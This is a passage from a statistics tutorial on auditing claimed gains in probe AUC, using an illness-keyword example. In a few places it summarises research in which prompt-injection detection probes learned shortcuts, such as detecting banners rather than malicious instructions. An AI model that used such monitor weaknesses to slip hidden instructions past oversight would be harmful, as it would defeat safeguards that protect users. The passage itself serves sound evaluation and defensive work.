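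| Ill patient's note | Healthy patient's note | Share of pairs | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | No keyword | 63% | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Keyword | Keyword | 7% | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| No keyword | No keyword | 27% | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| No keyword | Keyword | 3% | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| All pairs | | 100% | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Even with correct labels, the AUC rises by about 0.01. The pairs in which only the ill patient's note has a keyword add 0.012, and the conflict pairs subtract 0.002. The within-keyword AUC stays at 0.66 because the modification adds 0.5 to every note with a keyword, which leaves their order unchanged. Notes without a keyword gain nothing, so their order is also unchanged.

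Increasing the keyword's weight further would not help much. Under this rule, the AUC against concept labels can't exceed 0.86 at any weight, because 34% of the pairs never improve.

Matched rewrites would lead to the same conclusion. Removing the keyword from a note without changing the note's meaning lowers the score by 2.0 before the modification and 2.5 after it. Changing the patient from ill to healthy lowers it by only 0.6 in both cases, so the keyword's effect grows from 3.3 to 4.2 times that of illness.

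### Other modifications with similar headlines

Changing the rule shows what the same audit would find for other methods.

| Modification | Keyword labels | Concept labels | Within-keyword | Conflict pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: 2.0K + 0.6C | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| Stronger keyword: 2.5K + 0.6C | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| Stronger illness: 2.0K + 1.1C | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.26 |
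| Noise reduced by a fifth | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Weaker keyword: 1.0K + 0.6C | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.39 |

The method that actually strengthens illness gains only 0.01 on the team's measure, less than the method that strengthens the keyword, so anyone comparing methods by keyword labels would choose the wrong one.

Reducing the noise raises the headline figure from 0.95 to 0.98, just as strengthening the keyword does, but it also makes illness easier to detect, which strengthening the keyword does not. The conflict AUC still falls, because less noise also makes the keyword's advantage more reliable. A fall on conflict pairs is therefore not enough to reject the team's claim, and the last row shows that a rise is not enough to support it. The within-keyword AUC and the AUC among notes without a keyword are better evidence, since the presence of a keyword can't affect either.

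### The standard error of the within-keyword AUC

The within-keyword AUC depends on only 50 healthy patients' notes, so the auditor needs to know how precise it is. Hanley and McNeil give a formula for the standard error of an AUC θ, computed from n₊ positives and n₋ negatives:

SE² = [θ(1 − θ) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (n₊n₋)

Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both outrank one random negative, and Q₂ is the probability that one random positive outranks two random negatives. One can estimate both from the scores or use the approximations

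Q₁ = θ / (2 − θ) and Q₂ = 2θ² / (1 + θ)

These assume a particular distribution of scores, but Hanley and McNeil found that other distributions gave similar standard errors. With θ = 0.66, Q₁ is 0.493, Q₂ is 0.525 and θ² is 0.436. For 350 positives and 50 negatives,

SE² = (0.22 + 19.87 + 4.37) / 17,500 = 0.0014

The standard error is 0.037 and the 95% interval runs from about 0.59 to 0.73, so the probe does better than chance among notes with a keyword. The interval is wider for particular kinds of error. For example, with only the 20 negated notes as negatives, an AUC of 0.66 would have an interval of about 0.55 to 0.77.

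Hanley and McNeil state that halving the standard error takes four times as many cases, which assumes that both classes grow. If the 350 positives stay fixed, the auditor needs about 600 negatives to halve it, 12 times the current number. Even unlimited negatives would leave a standard error of 0.016, because the positives are also a sample.

Only one keyword note in eight is about a healthy patient, so finding 550 more of these negatives would mean reading about 4,400 more keyword notes. Reading 1,200 more would quadruple both classes, which would also halve the standard error. Searching for phrases such as "no fever" would find negatives faster, but they would not be a random sample of healthy patients' keyword notes.

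### The paired bootstrap

These standard errors describe one AUC at a time, but the team's claim is about a difference between two AUCs computed on the same notes. The two are correlated, so some of their error cancels. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) uses this correlation to reduce the standard error of the difference. The paired bootstrap does the same by resampling:

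1. Draw 500 notes at random from the 500 about ill patients, putting each one back before the next draw. Do the same for the healthy patients. Some notes will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Compute both AUCs on this sample and subtract the first from the second.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

Both AUCs must use the same drawn notes, because separate draws would discard the correlation.

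For the AUC against concept labels, the difference has a standard error of 0.018 and an interval of about −0.02 to 0.04 if the two results are treated as independent. Under the rule above, pairing reduces the standard error to about 0.002 and narrows the interval to 0.006 to 0.013. By Hanley and McNeil's formula for separate sets of cases, detecting a difference between 0.84 and 0.85 with 80% probability would require about 9,800 notes per class for each AUC. The benefit of pairing is unusually large here because each note keeps its noise value. In a real study, refitting the probe would change some of the noise and widen the interval.

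The gain on correct labels is therefore statistically significant, although none of it comes from illness. The auditor can conclude from significance that the AUC changed, but not why. For the conflict pairs, the change is about −0.07, with an interval of −0.09 to −0.05. The within-keyword difference is exactly zero in every resample. An estimate from real data would not be exactly zero, and an interval that includes zero isn't enough to establish that nothing changed. The auditor should decide beforehand how small a change must be to count as no change, as Klein did with a margin of 0.01, and check that the whole interval lies within that margin.

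If patients have several notes each, the bootstrap should resample patients instead of notes, because notes about the same patient are not independent. This matters more when each patient has many notes. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, resampled biographies by person and got almost the same interval as from resampling single claims, because the 67 positive claims came from 63 people. If 67 notes came from six patients, resampling notes would give an interval that is much too narrow.

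### Errors that would spoil the audit

The auditor also has to check how the team split its data, since a flawed split makes the before-and-after comparison unreliable. Clinics often copy text from one note to the next. Suppose 20% of the ill patients' test notes have near-copies in the training data, and the probe ranks them all above every healthy patient's note. If the AUC for the remaining notes is 0.84, the overall AUC becomes 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.84 = 0.87. This increase of 0.03 is three times the modification's real gain on concept labels.

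Rewrites with opposite labels lower accuracy instead when they are split between the training and test data. Yen's training data contained two versions of each example, one in which the text contradicted the model's memory and one in which it did not. When Yen split the versions at random, validation accuracy at one layer was 0.244, far below chance. Keeping both versions on the same side of the split raised it to 0.56. This makes split pairs a more plausible explanation for the below-chance AUCs in Agarwal's benchmark. Agarwal removed 87 passages that appeared in both the training and test data, but the search found only exact copies and would have missed every rewrite. For the clinic, keeping all of a patient's notes on the same side of the split handles most copied notes.

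Choosing the layer on the test data can also create an apparent improvement. If all 32 layers have a true AUC of 0.84, the highest measured AUC among them could average up to about 0.87 with these notes. A team that uses a fixed layer before the modification and the best-scoring layer after it could therefore report a gain where none exists.

The remedy is to choose the layer on other data. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) chose each probe's layer on 20% of that probe's training data. The probes were meant to detect prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material an AI agent reads. Most layers scored near 1.0, so the paper took the layer closest to the middle of the model among those within 0.005 of the best. The probes still learned a shortcut despite this careful selection. On applications represented in the training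 data, the median AUC was 0.99 in the standard test but 0.87 when each attack was compared with a clean twin. Training with matched negatives raised the 0.87 to 0.98.

Agarwal chose one layer per model by the average AUC of simple mean pooling on training data, so that the choice wouldn't favour the more elaborate pooling methods under test. The equivalent here would be to choose the layer using the unmodified activations. This slightly favours the baseline, which makes any gain over it more convincing. If the modification may have moved the concept to another layer, the auditor should choose a layer separately for each version, using validation data.

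Tuning the two versions unequally can also produce a false gain. Kantamneni and colleagues warn that choosing the best of many autoencoder probes by test AUC could make autoencoders appear better than the baselines. Differences in preprocessing can have a similar effect. In one of Yen's models, the software inserted the start-of-text token twice, and correcting this changed both the selected layer and the AUC.

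Finally, the auditor should ask how many concepts the team tested. Suppose a method has no effect on any of 20 concepts, and each estimated change in AUC has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The largest estimated change will average about 0.019, and there is a 40% chance that at least one concept will have a 95% interval entirely above zero. If the team reports only that concept, the method will appear to work. Some studies choose from far more candidates. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes 480 probes, one for each combination of six training datasets and 80 layers. It used one dataset to select the best probe from each training set, then tested those six further.

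Holm's correction accounts for multiple tests. With 20 tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large. Yen applied it to 21 layers. The probe's AUC on a controlled comparison of 108 claims with 62 others ranged from 0.28 to 0.98 across layers. At the layer where it reached 0.98, 95% of random directions scored between 0.09 and 0.91. At another layer, on a related comparison, the correction raised a p-value from 0.046 to 0.93. Only the last layer remained significant, and only for two of the three ways Yen drew random directions.

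### From results to a verdict

The audit doesn't support the team's claim. The modification made notes with a keyword easier to separate from notes without one, which slightly raised the AUC against correct labels. It didn't change the separation between ill and healthy patients among notes with the keyword or among notes without it.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, found a similar problem in a real probe for prompt injection. They placed banners with malicious instructions on screenshots of websites, and the probe separated these from clean screenshots with an AUC of 0.998. The AUC was also 0.998 when they compared clean screenshots with ones whose banners contained gibberish in the same font, colour and position. Between malicious and gibberish banners, the AUC was 0.489, which is about chance. They had found no problem when they shuffled the labels or tried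 a wide range of regularisation strengths.

These controls don't prove that meaning had no effect on the probe. The direct comparison had only 20 banners of each kind, and its interval of 0.33 to 0.65 allows for a moderate effect. Against harmless instructions, the AUC was 0.718, although these came from just five templates. Li and colleagues therefore conclude only that the probe distinguishes clean screenshots from this kind of attack, not that it detects malicious content or that content has no effect on it.

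The same approach gives the following conclusions for an illness probe. "Within both groups" means separately among notes with a keyword and among notes without one.

| Pattern of results | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| AUC against keyword labels rises, with no concept labels | The probe predicts the word list better |
| AUC against concept labels rises but stays the same within both groups | The keyword, or something that accompanies it, became easier to detect |
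| AUC against concept labels rises within both groups | Illness, or an unmeasured attribute that accompanies it, became easier to detect |
| Conflict AUC rises but AUC stays the same within both groups | The keyword has less influence, but illness is no easier to detect |
| Little change within the groups, with wide intervals | The test set is too small to decide |
| AUC near 1 for every kind of pair, before and after | The concept was already separable, so AUC can't show an improvement |
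| High overall AUC, but far below 0.5 on negated notes | The probe ranks negated notes in reverse |
| The old probe fails on the new activations and a retrained one succeeds | The direction changed, which isn't necessarily an improvement |
| The gain disappears with a clean split or equal tuning | The original comparison is not evidence for the method |

### What a report should state

A reader can check a claim of improvement if the report gives:

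- the definition of the concept, the precision and recall of the labels, and the agreement between labellers;
- the number of test texts in each combination of keyword and concept;
- the AUC before and after the modification, and that of a text-only baseline, on the same texts;
- the AUC for each kind of pair, with separate results for negated texts and for each word sense;
- a paired interval for every change, the unit of resampling (notes or patients), and whether the interval includes variation from retraining the probe;
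- how the researchers split the data, removed copies and chose the layer and regularisation;
- every concept, layer and setting they tried, including those that showed no gain;
- how they combined AUCs from several datasets. In *Latent Undertow* (2026), one probe had an average AUC of 0.844 over seven datasets but 0.747 when the scores were pooled, because pooling also compares positives from one dataset with negatives from another.
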